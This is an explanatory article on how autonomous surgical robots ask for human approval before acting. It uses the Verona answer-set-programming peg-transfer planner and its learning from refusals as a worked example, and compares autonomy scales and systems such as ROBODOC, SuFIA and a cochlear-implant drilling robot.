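# Human approval of autonomous robot plans in surgery: how the designs work and whether they make surgery safer

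## What does it mean for a surgical robot to ask permission?

An approval gate is a point at which a robot must wait for a person's consent before it acts. In surgery, gates matter for robots that can work out their own next step. A program reads the sensors, works out an action or a whole plan, shows it to the surgeon and waits for an answer. Some research systems stop this way before every small movement. A few commercial robots, including some that cut bone, stop once, before the automatic part of the operation begins.

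*Inductive learning of surgical task knowledge from intra-operative expert feedback* (2022), by Meli, Bombieri and colleagues at the University of Verona, gives a small, clear example. The group ran a simulated robot through peg transfer, an exercise in which trainee surgeons move rings between pegs with two instruments. Each coloured ring belongs on the peg of its own colour. The task requires planning, as Meli and Fiorini explain in *Inductive Learning of Robot Task Knowledge from Raw Data* (2025). Each robot arm reaches only part of the board, so an arm that can reach a ring but not its peg has to carry the ring to the centre and hand it to the other arm. Another ring may already occupy the target peg. If a ring starts on a peg, the robot has to lift it off before moving it elsewhere.

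At one point in the simulation, the second arm had gripped the yellow ring, which was still on a peg. The planning program proposed `move(psm2, peg, yellow)`, which would send the arm to the yellow peg. The arm first had to pull the ring off the peg it was on, but the experimenters had deliberately left that action out of the program's knowledge. The person at the keyboard refused the move and typed `extract(psm2, ring, yellow)` instead, and the arm pulled the ring off.

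"Asking permission" here means only that the program shows one action on a screen and waits until somebody types yes, no or the name of a different action. This test involved no physical robot or patient.

### Who moves the instrument

Most surgical robots in use have no reason to ask permission, because they make no decisions. They work by teleoperation: the surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a camera picture, and the instruments inside the patient follow the surgeon's hands. The best-known example is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, with almost 7,000 installed and more than 10 million procedures performed, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022). A computer translates the surgeon's movements into movements of the robot's joints and can filter out tremor. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017)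 describes this translation as complex and hidden from the operator. But the computer doesn't start any movement itself. The surgeon decides on and commands each movement in a single action, so there is no separate decision by the robot to approve.

Most of what is called robotic surgery is still telemanipulation under the surgeon's full control, according to *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found that 86% of the robots it reviewed need the surgeon's continuous control.

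In shared control of one motion, the person and the machine act on the same instrument at the same time. The Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, designed for work such as retinal surgery, lets the surgeon guide the tool while it adds a counteracting force in proportion to the force at the tool's tip. With the MAKO robot for bone surgery, the surgeon moves the cutting tool freely until it reaches a virtual boundary, where the robot's arm resists. Yip and Das class both as shared control. Neither robot asks for the surgeon's consent, because it only corrects or limits a movement the surgeon is already making.

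Shared autonomy instead splits the decisions or actions within a task between the robot and the person, who usually take turns. In the yellow ring example, the grasp came from the planner and the extraction from the person, and the robot's arm performed both. Meli and Fiorini describe their later framework as "interleaving human and autonomous execution".

Under supervised autonomy, the robot executes a task by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. Medicine already uses machines that alter tissue this way, without a hand on the tool. The standard example is the bone-milling robot ROBODOC, now sold as TSolution One. Its software generates a path for the cutter from CT scans of the patient's leg, the surgeon verifies the path, and the robot mills the cavity for an implant while the surgeon watches. With CyberKnife, a robot that aims beams of radiation at tumours, the surgeon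 similarly adjusts a plan that the software has drawn up and then oversees its delivery. Gumbs and colleagues also include laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers make the cuts in a programmed sequence.

A robot that needs approval waits until a person says yes, while a robot that is only supervised continues unless a person intervenes. The literature often blurs this distinction. Meli and colleagues call their system "supervised autonomy", although it waits for approval before every action, and Nagy and Haidegger use the same term for a level on a scale. ROBODOC needs approval before it starts milling and is supervised while it mills.

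Designs also differ in what the person is approving. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes automatic behaviour, which is predictable and copes only with small variations, from autonomous behaviour, in which the system plans its tasks and can adapt to large changes. A bone mill that follows a path fixed in advance is close to automatic. The Verona planner chooses its next action from current sensor data, so the person at the keyboard may not know the next proposal until it appears.

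### Levels of autonomy

Engineers and regulators usually describe surgical robots by a level of autonomy from 0 to 5. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the scale in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2017, and the blog post *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017) reproduces their definitions. They took the idea from the levels of automated driving. Lee and colleagues later adapted the scale and spelled out the surgeon's part at each level:

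| Level | Name | The surgeon's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Decides on, performs and monitors every action |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Controls all movements directly and continuously; the robot steadies, guides or limits them |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Selects a preprogrammed task and supplies the information it needs |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Selects or revises one of the plans that the robot proposes, and approves it |
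| 4 | High autonomy | Approves the plan that the robot has selected, supervises, and steps in if necessary |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Has no required task, but may supervise and step in |

The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0 because the machine only carries out the surgeon's wishes, and Attanasio and colleagues do the same. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot and put teleoperation at level 1. This is why *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026) places most commercial systems at level 0 while Gumbs and colleagues place most robotic surgery at level 1, even though they agree about what the machines do.

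The disagreement is more serious at higher levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues rate TSolution One at level 3 because it proposes a plan for the individual patient and the surgeon approves it. Gumbs and colleagues call the same kind of bone milling a level-4 action because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. Both ratings seem defensible, but they are based on different parts of the procedure.

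The scale is a coarse measure of how a surgical robot asks permission. Levels 3 and 4 both include human approval, so the level alone does not show whether the surgeon chose among several plans or accepted the only one offered. The Verona system also fits the scale poorly. Yang and colleagues' definition of level 3 includes robots that rely on a human to approve a strategy, as the Verona system does, but it also says that such robots can perform a task without close oversight. A person who must answer before every grasp is overseeing the robot closely. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) makes a related criticism about clinical robots in general, that a single label does not show who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system.

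### Four functions, and a definition of the gate

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, gives a more detailed description in its technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). The report offers non-mandatory guidance to manufacturers whose devices have some degree of autonomy. It divides the work of a device and its operator into four functions, each of which the human, the computer or both can perform.

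The same division appears in older research on control rooms and cockpits. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give short definitions, with "implementing" where the IEC has "execute":

- Monitor: take in information to perceive the state of the system.
- Generate: formulate options or strategies for reaching the goal.
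- Select: decide on one option or strategy.
- Execute: carry out the chosen option.

In the exchange over the yellow ring, the planner generated the move to the peg, but the person had the power to select and turned it down, so the robot executed nothing. The person then generated another option, the extraction, and the robot executed it. Both the program and the person monitored throughout, the program by receiving the state of the scene as a set of facts and the person by comparing the proposal with the scene.

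In an approval gate, the machine generates plans, a human selects one, and the machine executes it. Changing who does any of these steps makes it a different design. If the surgeon does all three, it is teleoperation. If the surgeon generates and selects the plan but shares its execution with the robot, it is shared control, as with MAKO. If the machine also selects the plan and starts without waiting, there is no approval gate, even if someone is watching closely.

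Kaber and Endsley's list of ten ways to divide the functions includes this combination, in which the computer generates options, the human selects one and the computer implements it. They call it a "rigid system". A neighbouring entry, "decision support", differs in that the human and the computer both generate options. A surgical robot that accepts only yes or no is a rigid system. If the person can also name the action to execute, as in Verona, the design has a human fallback and is closer to decision support.

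A planner that displays a single action has already done part of the selecting, because it has discarded any others its rules allowed. The human can only accept or veto that action, which is still a real power because the robot cannot move without consent. The word "approval" covers both accepting the only plan on the screen and choosing one plan out of five, although these are different mental tasks.

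The four functions describe who does what and do not measure danger. Chinzei, who led the work on the first international safety standard for surgical robots, writes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019) that one of the technical report's most important messages is that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk, or less autonomy less risk. Autonomy can, however, create new ways for a hazardous situation to arise. Chinzei's example is an operator who loses track of what is going on.

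### How gates differ

Designs with a gate differ in how much one approval covers, when the robot asks for it, and what happens after a refusal.

One approval can cover anything from a single elementary action to an entire plan. Under per-action approval, the person consents to each action separately. In Meli and Fiorini's description of peg transfer, an arm moving a ring from one peg to another must move to the ring, grasp it, extract it, move to the new peg and release it. The robot would therefore make five requests for one ring, and more if the ring has to change arms. Under plan approval, one consent covers the whole sequence, as when a surgeon accepts the complete cutting path for a bone. Someone approving a single action judges whether it is right for the scene as it looks now, but someone approving a plan has to judge whether every step will still be right when its turn comes.

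When a robot should ask depends partly on anatomy. Yip and Das note that orthopaedics was among the first fields to use automation because bone hardly deforms, so a plan made from scans before the operation still fits the patient on the table. Soft tissue shifts, so brain surgery, for instance, needs fresh imaging during the operation. For soft tissue, approval given the day before is less useful than approval given seconds before the action. A robot can also ask at irregular moments. Lee and colleagues' level 4 includes systems that carry out an approved plan and consult the surgeon again only when their uncertainty exceeds the limits for guaranteed safety.

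After refusing a proposal, the surgeon may pick another of the robot's proposals or edit the refused one, as CyberKnife's users can before treatment. In designs with a human fallback, the surgeon names the next action, which is harder than answering yes or no. In the Verona simulation, the user had to type the action in the planner's logical notation. Meli and colleagues would like surgeons to use spoken commands instead. They add that a real robot would also have to learn the movement for any action that is new to it.

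## How does the robot write a plan that a surgeon can read?

In the Verona simulation, the person who refused a move had to type the replacement in the planner's own notation, a logic language called answer set programming (ASP). A programmer writes rules, and a program called a solver searches for sets of facts and actions that satisfy all the rules. The description of the scene, the rules and the finished plan all consist of short statements such as `grasp(psm1, ring, red)`.

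### The board, the arms and the camera

The Verona group uses the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform that Intuitive Surgical provides. The kit derives from the first-generation da Vinci, according to *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025). Two instrument arms, `psm1` and `psm2`, work over a small board. The board has red, green, blue and yellow rings, one peg of each colour, and grey pegs where rings can start or wait. When one arm hands a ring to the other at the centre, the receiving arm grips it on the side opposite the first arm.

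The solver can't use an image or a joint angle directly. A depth camera records the board as a cloud of coloured points, and software sorts the points by colour and fits a ring shape to them to find each ring's position. The positions of the arms and the angles of the grippers come from sensors in the robot. Meli and Fiorini give the tests that turn these numbers into facts:

| Fact | Test |
|---|---|
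| `at(A, ring, C)` | Arm A is less than one ring radius from the centre of the ring of colour C |
| `at(A, peg, C)` | Arm A is less than one ring radius from the tip of the peg, and above it |
| `placed(ring, C1, peg, C2)` | The ring's centre is less than one ring radius from the tip of the peg, and below it |
| `reachable(A, O, C)` | Arm A is nearer to the object than the other arm is, along one horizontal axis |
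| `closed_gripper(A)` | The gripper's opening angle is below π/8, or 22.5 degrees |

Some of these thresholds are rough. Meli and Fiorini chose π/8 by trial, because the sensors don't read exactly zero when the gripper is shut. Each test also discards detail. An arm at the exact centre of a ring produces the same fact as an arm just inside its radius.

### A precondition, an effect and a constraint

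In the rules, a capital letter stands for any arm (`A`) or colour (`C`), and `t` is the number of a step in the plan. The sign `:-` means "if". Meli and Fiorini's precondition for grasping, taken out of a longer list, looks like this:

```
0 { grasp(A, ring, C, t) : at(A, ring, C, t) } 1.
```

The rule means that an arm may grasp a ring if it is at that ring. The 0 and 1 are the minimum and maximum number of such actions in one step, so the solver may also leave the grasp out. The full program lists every action between the same braces, which limits the robot to one action at a time.

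Effects need a pair of rules, one for how a fact begins and one for how it ends:

```
initiated(closed_gripper(A), t) :- grasp(A, ring, C, t-1).
terminated(closed_gripper(A), t) :- release(A, t-1).
```

A gripper becomes closed one step after a grasp and stops being closed one step after a release. For the steps in between, the program relies on a general principle, the law of inertia. Applied to the gripper, it reads:

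```
holds(closed_gripper(A), t) :- initiated(closed_gripper(A), t).
holds(closed_gripper(A), t) :- holds(closed_gripper(A), t-1), not terminated(closed_gripper(A), t).
```

The same law applies to every other fact. Once something makes a fact true, it stays true until something makes it false. Without this law, the solver couldn't conclude at step 4 that a gripper that closed at step 2 is still closed.

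A constraint has nothing in front of the "if":

```
:- move(A, peg, C1, t), placed(ring, C2, peg, C1, t).
```

The two statements must never be true together, so an arm must not move to a peg that already has a ring on it. In *Towards inductive learning of surgical task knowledge*, Meli, Fiorini and Sridharan (2020) wrote the same rule in a form closer to English before translating it: "impossible move(A, P, C) if on(R, _, P, C)". Other constraints forbid moving a closed gripper to a ring and carrying away a ring that is still on a peg.

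The goal is also a constraint, which rules out any plan that ends with a ring off its own peg when the arms can reach both the ring and the peg.

### A plan worked out by hand

*Inductive learning of answer set programs for autonomous surgical task planning* (Meli, Sridharan and Fiorini, 2021) describes one real scene as a list of facts. The red ring is on a grey peg within reach of arm 1. The blue ring lies on the board within reach of arm 2. Arm 1 can reach the red and blue pegs, and arm 2 can reach the green and yellow ones. Both grippers are open.

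No arm is at a ring yet, so the rules allow only moves. Arm 1 may go to the red ring, the red peg or the blue peg. Arm 2 may go to the blue ring, the green peg or the yellow peg. Arm 1 may not go to the blue ring because it is out of reach. The rules as printed also block every grey peg, including the empty ones, because one grey peg is occupied and the program identifies pegs only by colour.

Four of the six permitted moves send an empty gripper to a peg, which achieves nothing. The solver excludes them by looking for the shortest plan. It looks for a plan of one step, then of two, and adds steps until some sequence reaches the goal. For the red ring it needs five actions:

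| Action | Why the rules allow it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| `move(psm1, ring, red)` | The ring is in reach and the gripper is open | Arm 1 is at the ring |
| `grasp(psm1, ring, red)` | Arm 1 is at the ring | The gripper is closed and arm 1 holds the ring |
| `extract(psm1, ring, red)` | Arm 1 holds the ring | The ring is off the grey peg |
| `move(psm1, peg, red)` | The peg is in reach and empty, and the ring is free | Arm 1 is at the red peg |
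| `release(psm1)` | Arm 1 holds the ring | The ring is on the red peg and the gripper is open |

The blue ring needs seven more actions. Arm 2 moves to the ring, grasps it and carries it to the centre, and this last action also brings arm 1 to the ring. Arm 1 grasps the ring, arm 2 releases it, and arm 1 moves to the blue peg and lets go. Arm 2 has to release the ring before arm 1 moves to the peg because a constraint forbids that move while both arms hold the same ring.

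The result is an answer set, which lists the actions and the facts that hold at each step. Either ring can come first under these rules, since both orders take twelve actions.

### The 2020 system

Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, connected a planner of this kind to a physical robot. Their system has three modules. A task-reasoning module runs the rules through Clingo, a widely used ASP solver. A situation-awareness module produces the facts and monitors for failures. A control module turns each named action into a movement.

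The control module learned its movements from people. Three users of differing skill each performed the exercise five times by teleoperation, and the module stored the typical shape of each movement in an equation:

τ · dv/dt = K(g − x) − D·v − K(g − x₀)·s + K·f(s)

Here x is the instrument's position, v its velocity, x₀ its starting point and g its target, while τ sets the pace. The term K(g − x) pulls the instrument towards the target like a spring, D·v damps the motion, and f(s) adds the learned shape. As s shrinks from 1 towards 0 during the movement, f(s) fades, so by the end only the spring and the damper act and the instrument settles on the target. If the ring shifts, g changes and the path bends towards the new target. Pegs add a repelling force.

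The plan doesn't show how the arm will move. Someone who reads `move(psm1, ring, red)` learns where the arm is going, but not its speed or the curve it will take.

During each movement, the situation-awareness module runs checks specific to that action. While an arm approaches a ring, the camera must keep detecting the ring. While an arm carries a ring to a peg, the ring must not fall and the peg must stay free. If a check fails, the module interrupts the movement and sends updated facts to the solver, which makes a new plan. In one test, the first grasp of the yellow ring failed. The module reported a fallen ring, and the new plan sent arm 1 back to it. The program needs no separate recovery routine for a fallen ring because the solver can plan from there as it would from any other starting position.

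The solver can also find manoeuvres that the programmers didn't specify. When rings of the wrong colour occupied the coloured pegs, it parked one on a grey peg to make room. In another scene, the programmers relaxed the limit of one action at a time, and both arms worked at once.

Planning took between 0.11 and 0.13 seconds in these scenes. It took 1.78 seconds with four rings that all had to change arms, and 8.64 seconds when the solver also had to prefer the nearest ring. The design worked in a handful of scenes, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated runs. Ginesi and colleagues mention occasional vision errors, which they attribute to the lighting and the small set-up.

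Planning can also be slow. Meli, Sridharan and Fiorini simulated 1,000 starting arrangements with a later set of hand-written rules. When only one arm could act at a time, the solver found no plan within 200 seconds for six of them. In those cases, a surgeon would have had no plan to approve. A supervisor could follow the 2020 robot's facts and plan, but the robot didn't wait for approval.

### When the anatomy differs from the model

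Unlike rings and pegs, tissue changes shape when it is handled. In retraction, an instrument grips a layer of tissue and pulls it aside to expose what is underneath, such as a tumour. The layer is fixed to its surroundings at attachment points, and pulling close to one of these points can tear the tissue.

In *Autonomous tissue retraction with a biomechanically informed logic based framework* (2021), Meli, Tagliabue and colleagues adapted the planner to this task in simulation. Their program divides the tissue into a grid of possible grasping points. New facts record which points lie near an attachment, whether the target is visible and whether the force on the tissue has passed a limit. One constraint forbids pulling upwards once the force is too high, and the solver then searches for another action, such as moving the tissue sideways. This happened 36 times in 100 simulated retractions.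 Across all their tests of replanning, the robot exposed about 97% of the target on average. Finer grids slowed planning, which took about a quarter of a second with 25 grasping points and about ten seconds with 100.

The robot relies on a computer model of the tissue, which runs during the operation, to estimate the force rather than measuring it. The estimate depends on where the model puts the attachment points. The team may know their positions only roughly before the operation.

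The system in *Deliberation in autonomous robotic surgery* (Tagliabue, Meli and colleagues, 2022) plans on the model beforehand, then keeps comparing the model with the real tissue. It measures the median distance between the tissue surface recorded by the camera and the surface in the model, corrected for the difference at rest. Above 2 mm, the robot halves its speed and a neural network re-estimates the attachment points from the shape of the tissue. Above 4 mm, the robot stops and replans with the new estimate. Above 6 mm, it stops and a person has to take over. The team set these thresholds by experiment.

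In 16 simulated cases, the researchers gave the planner a model with too many or too few attachment points. The new system exposed the target in 13 of them, and the 2021 version did so in 11. The new system failed in two cases that the older version solved, and the researchers suspect that the starting model was especially inaccurate in those cases. The highest forces occurred mostly when the tissue had attachments that were missing from the model. The plan could then choose a grip right beside a missing attachment, and the force estimate rose sharply only after the network had found that attachment.

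The physical tests used silicone sheets stitched to a board. Eight of nine runs reached the target of 80% exposure. The ninth reached 71%, although its model had the attachments right. The estimated force exceeded the limit of 0.3 newtons at least once in eight of the nine runs, peaking at 1.2 newtons. The written rule about force therefore changes what the robot does after the limit has been passed, but doesn't keep the force under it. The title of *Bayesian Retraction Optimization for Tissue Attachment Mapping in Surgical Dissection* (2026) suggests that locating attachments was still a research topic that year.

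### What a person can check

A readable plan lets the person at an approval gate check more than the next action. Comparing the plan for the yellow ring with the table above makes it easy to see that the planner left out the extraction. The person can name the missing action in the planner's terms, and a programmer can see which rule to add. Ginesi and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, arguing that human experts can neither explain nor monitor the plans those networks produce.

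Surgeons could also review the rules before the robot touches a patient. The solver returns only plans that satisfy every constraint, so surgeons who agree that an arm must never move to an occupied peg don't have to check each new plan for that error, as long as the facts given to the solver are right. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that participants agreed autonomy must be interpretable to win acceptance from regulators and the profession.

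It is not yet known whether surgeons would understand the plans. The Verona experiments measured planning times, exposure and forces, and Meli and Fiorini leave a user study to future work. The action names are fairly easy to follow, but the rules are harder. The goal is written as a ban on a ring *not* being on its peg, which would probably puzzle most people on first reading. A surgeon would more likely see a translation, which someone would have to check against the code.

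### Readable rules, wrong facts

The guarantee about constraints covers only the step from facts to plan. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) notes that planning methods of this type assume the state of the task is "already available as reliable symbolic facts". That assumption can fail in the Verona tests, where Meli and Fiorini treat an arm as holding a ring when it is at the ring and its gripper is closed. A gripper that has closed on air in the middle of the ring meets both conditions. The planner would then propose extracting or carrying a ring that the arm doesn't have, and every line of its reasoning would look correct. The 2020 system might catch the error during the next movement, when its checks for a fallen ring begin.

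Missing facts are more worrying. In ASP, `not` means "not known to be true", and a constraint applies only when all its conditions are among the facts. If the camera fails to detect a ring on a peg, the fact `placed` is absent, so the software treats the peg as empty and the rule against moving to an occupied peg has no effect.

To catch either error, the person has to look at the scene itself and compare it with the facts, because reading the plan more carefully won't reveal it. A clear view is harder to get inside a body than over a pegboard. The editorial *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* lists obstructed views, changing light and tissue deformation among the conditions that can make perception software less reliable. It recommends that robots detect when they have too little information to act.

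One way to do that is to attach a source and a degree of confidence to each fact before it reaches the planner, as *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) proposes for robots in general. This would help when an image is blurred, but much less when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong fact. Tagliabue and colleagues' comparison of model and tissue seems stronger because it tests the planner's assumptions against a separate measurement, although it still relies on the camera.

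### Who writes the rules

Peg transfer needs only six kinds of action and a few constraints, so a programmer can write them all. Real operations are much less orderly. *RoboAssist* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot that assists surgeons, argues that writing such logic by hand becomes difficult as human activities and the links between tasks vary. Its planner can only partly observe what the surgeon is doing. It keeps the surgeon's apparent activity separate from the tasks the robot can carry out, and requires evidence before that activity can trigger a task.

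Surgical records could supply some of the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (2026) combines a language model with symbolic methods to extract actions, preconditions and effects from 2,660 notes by nine surgeons. The output is written in a standard planning language, and clinicians can check it against medical standards. The resulting planning models generalised to unseen operations better than those that language models produced on their own. They describe how surgeons work but don't yet control a robot, which the paper leaves to further advances. The Verona group's own method learns rules from recorded examples and from the surgeon's refusals.

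Other recent designs keep the readable conditions but use learning for more of the rest of the plan. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) deals with debridement, the removal of damaged tissue. It identifies a set of skills from a single expert demonstration and gives each one explicit conditions for starting and finishing, which it checks using camera and movement data. Some skills are conventional programs and others are learned policies, and both run in the same plan. A surgeon could read when a learned skill may start and what it should achieve, but not how it will move the instrument in between.

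## What happens when the robot asks before every action?

In the Verona group's approval loop, the person checks the plan one action at a time, and the robot moves only after each answer. Meli and colleagues built the first version in 2022, and Meli and Fiorini extended it in 2025. Both versions follow the same steps:

1. The camera and the arm sensors produce the context, the set of facts that hold at that moment.
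2. The solver combines the context with the rules and returns a sequence of actions.
3. The program presents the first action in the sequence and waits.
4. The person approves or refuses it. After a refusal, the person names another action.
5. The robot executes the approved or named action, and the program stores the exchange.

The movement changes the scene, so the sensors produce a new context and the loop starts again. The plan for the red and blue rings has twelve actions, so the person would have to answer twelve times even if they agreed with every step.

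The program stores each answer with its context. Actions the person approves or names become positive examples, and actions the person refuses become negative ones. In the 2025 version, a yes records only that the action was allowed in that scene, not that it was the best choice. A no is stronger because the rules must never produce that action in that scene again. After a refusal, a learning program rewrites the rules to fit the stored examples.

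The loop does not check the person's own commands. The robot executes the action the person names, and the program saves it as a correct example. Someone who typed `psm1` instead of `psm2` could move the wrong arm and cause the program to save an incorrect example.

### When the planner has nothing to propose

The person may also have to choose an action without having refused one first. In Ginesi and colleagues' 2020 system, the solver looked for actions whose preconditions held and, if there were none, returned "Unsatisfiable" instead of a plan. In the same situation, the 2022 loop asks the person to name an action. The robot executes it, and the program stores it as a positive example.

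An "unsatisfiable" result is probably harder for the person to handle than a wrong proposal, which gives some idea of what the planner has missed. For example, if the planner proposes carrying away a ring that is still on a peg, it evidently lacks a rule about extraction. An "unsatisfiable" result may mean that the scene offers no permitted action or that a rule is missing, and the person has to work out the next step without a proposal to react to.

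### The yellow ring and the blue ring

The 2022 test used both routes to human fallback. It used the first when the person refused the move to the peg and had the robot extract the yellow ring instead.

The learner now had one positive example, of extraction, and one negative example, the refused move to a peg. Meli and colleagues assume that if a person refuses an action, the rules behind it are probably wrong, so their program discards every rule that mentions the action and learns new ones from the stored examples. The single extraction example was enough to produce a sensible rule, that an arm may extract a ring it is holding. The learner produced no rule for moving to a peg because it had no example in which such a move was allowed.

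This caused a problem at the next step. The ring was free, and the right action was now the one the person had just refused, `move(psm2, peg, yellow)`. The planner couldn't propose it because it no longer had a rule for moving to any peg, so the person had to type that action too. The learner could then compare a scene in which the move was wrong with one in which it was right. From these it produced a precondition that lets an arm move to any peg within its reach, and a constraint that forbids the move while the ring in the arm's gripper is still on a peg.

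The robot then completed the blue ring, including the extraction, without correction. Meli and colleagues label this part "autonomous". Since their system requires approval before every action, the word presumably means the planner proposed every step and the person only had to agree.

The learner ran three times in all, twice in parallel after the refusal and once after the typed move. Each run took at most about 6 seconds and selected from about 400 candidate rules for the relevant action.

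The person therefore had to type two commands to supply one missing piece of knowledge, because the program discarded the sound part of its rule for moving along with the faulty part. The program may also have lost a safeguard. The 2020 planner had a rule against placing a ring on an occupied peg. If the 2022 program started with a similar ban on moving to an occupied peg, the refusal would have deleted it, and the new rules don't restore it. The person would then have to watch for a mistake that the program couldn't have made before.

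The test shows that the loop works from start to finish in one simulated scene with one action deliberately left out, but not how often a surgeon would have to step in during a longer task.

### Why the robot has to ask

The Verona group chose this design because they don't trust the robot's rules enough to run them unattended. Programmers seldom know everything about a complex task, and Meli and colleagues expect them to miss at least anomalies and rare sequences of events.

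Rules learned from recordings have further weaknesses. Meli and Fiorini started with three recordings of a person doing peg transfer by teleoperation, which contained 21 releases but only five moves to the centre for a hand-over. Software had to work out where each action began and ended and which movements were the same kind of action, and its mistakes carried over into the rules. One learned rule lets an arm extract a ring if its gripper is closed, the ring is on a peg and any arm is at the ring. The planner could therefore command arm 1 to extract a ring that only arm 2 has reached. A person looking at the board should easily spot that mistake.

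In Meli and Fiorini's design, a person must approve every action before the robot performs it. They claim that this makes execution safe, barring human error. The system also learns from the person's answers, but it runs the learning algorithm only after a refusal because running it after every step would take too much computation.

### From a command line to an operating room

The 2022 test ran in CoppeliaSim, a robot simulator, and the person typed every answer at a command line. Typing would be awkward for a surgeon, whose hands are usually busy. A surgeon could give a simple go-ahead with a foot pedal, but couldn't use it to name an action. With the XACT robot, the physician already uses a pedal to control the needle's advance along a planned path, according to the device description published by Innolitics.

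Meli and colleagues propose that the surgeon give commands by voice. The surgeon could say "extract the yellow ring, then move it to the yellow peg", and language software would translate the sentence into the planner's notation. This sentence covers both commands that the person had to type in the test. Meli and Fiorini also propose that the robot speak to the surgeon.

Some evidence suggests that spoken commands for whole actions are practical. Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs (2017), in *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks*, asked ten engineering students to direct a two-armed robot through a short version of peg transfer with three rings. With spoken commands, a run averaged 77.1 seconds and 0.20 drops. The robot working alone was faster, at 60.6 seconds, but averaged 0.70 drops. The students chose every action themselves, so the experiment tested human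 commands rather than approval of a robot's proposals. Still, the results suggest that a person can take part in every action without making the task impractically slow.

Telling the robot to perform a new action wouldn't by itself teach it the movement. The simulated arm carried out the extraction as soon as the person typed it, so the software must already have contained a suitable movement, even though the planner had no rule for using it. For a real robot, Meli and colleagues suggest learning such movements with the kind of equations the 2020 system used.

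The 2025 version assumes that programmers have listed every possible action and every kind of fact in advance. Meli and Fiorini admit that this may be infeasible in a real clinic. If a surgeon refused a movement because of bleeding and the program had no fact for bleeding, it would store the refusal without the reason, and the learner might link the refusal to some other feature of the scene.

### What other robots do after a refusal

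The Verona robot responds to a refusal by asking for another action. Other designs try again, hand over the instruments or stop altogether.

Hu (2017), in *Semi-Automation in Image-guided Robotic Brain Surgery*, programmed a Raven II research robot to remove traces of tumour left after a surgeon has taken out most of it. The tests used a model of the cavity left in the brain. The robot scans the cavity, proposes up to three paths for its suction tool and estimates how long each will take. The surgeon approves one, the robot follows it, and the cycle repeats until the camera detects no more tumour. If a step fails, the program deletes its plans, moves the robot to a safe region and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The same would presumably happen if the surgeon rejected all three paths. Unlike the Verona system, Hu's program doesn't learn from the failure, so it could well propose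 much the same paths again.

*SuFIA* (Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built around a large language model. The surgeon describes a task in ordinary language, and the model writes a plan and the code to carry it out, without asking for approval of each step. If the model can't find an object or determine how to proceed, it returns control of the arms to the surgeon, who can later tell it to take over again. This resembles the Verona group's second route, except that the surgeon performs the missing action by teleoperation, so the robot needs no stored movement for it.

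The handover works only if the system detects a problem. Moghani and colleagues recorded five failures in ten attempts to pass a needle between the arms of a physical robot, two in planning and three in execution. Approving each action by name might not have helped much with the planning errors. In the simulated tasks, these included turning a gripper to the wrong angle and lifting a tube to the wrong height. A request such as `grasp(psm1, ring, red)` doesn't show angles or heights, so the robot could still move incorrectly after a surgeon approved the correct action.

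Software can also refuse actions. In *MedVLA*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to guide a needle with a tip about 10 micrometres wide through a tiny hole in a flexible electrode. The model picks one of seven functions, such as aligning or inserting the needle. A separate program then checks that the function is on the list and that its preconditions hold, for example that the needle is aligned and the image is in focus. A refusal triggers an emergency stop, a hardware check and an alarm, and a human operator takes control. Xie and colleagues rejected automatic replanning because they couldn't fully guarantee its safety. The robot succeeded in 95 of 100 trials. Such checks can run before every action without tiring anyone, but they catch only the problems that their programmers anticipated.

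The design of *RoboAssist*, the humanoid surgical assistant, also lets the system cancel an approval. For instance, the robot may have to wait to hand over instruments and gauze until it has seen evidence that disinfection is complete or a person has confirmed it. If later evidence contradicts the confirmation, the system cancels both the confirmation and the tasks that depend on it. The Verona robot has less need for this because each approval covers a single action that follows immediately.

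### Pauses during operations on patients

Surgeons have used stepwise confirmation in real operations, though with far fewer stops. Caversaccio, Wimmer and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation*, tested a robot that drills a narrow tunnel through the bone behind the ear. The surgeon later threads the electrodes of a hearing implant through this tunnel, which passes within a millimetre of the facial nerve. The robot therefore stops 3 mm before reaching the level of the nerve, and the team scans the patient's head and measures the clearances. The surgeon then decides whether the robot may continue.

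In three of the nine patients, the surgeon switched to the conventional operation. The team couldn't scan the first of them. In the second, the tunnel would have run too close to the facial nerve, and in the third, too close to the ear canal. When the surgeons opened the bone, they saw that the drill's path was clear of the nerve in all three cases. The decisions to switch still seem reasonable. The team required 0.3 mm of clearance from the nerve, and the second patient's scan showed only 0.22 mm. All nine patients received their implants and kept their facial nerve function.

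A surgeon who refuses the robot's plan here goes back to a familiar operation, so nobody has to work out what the robot should do instead. That makes refusing easier than in a procedure that only the robot can perform.

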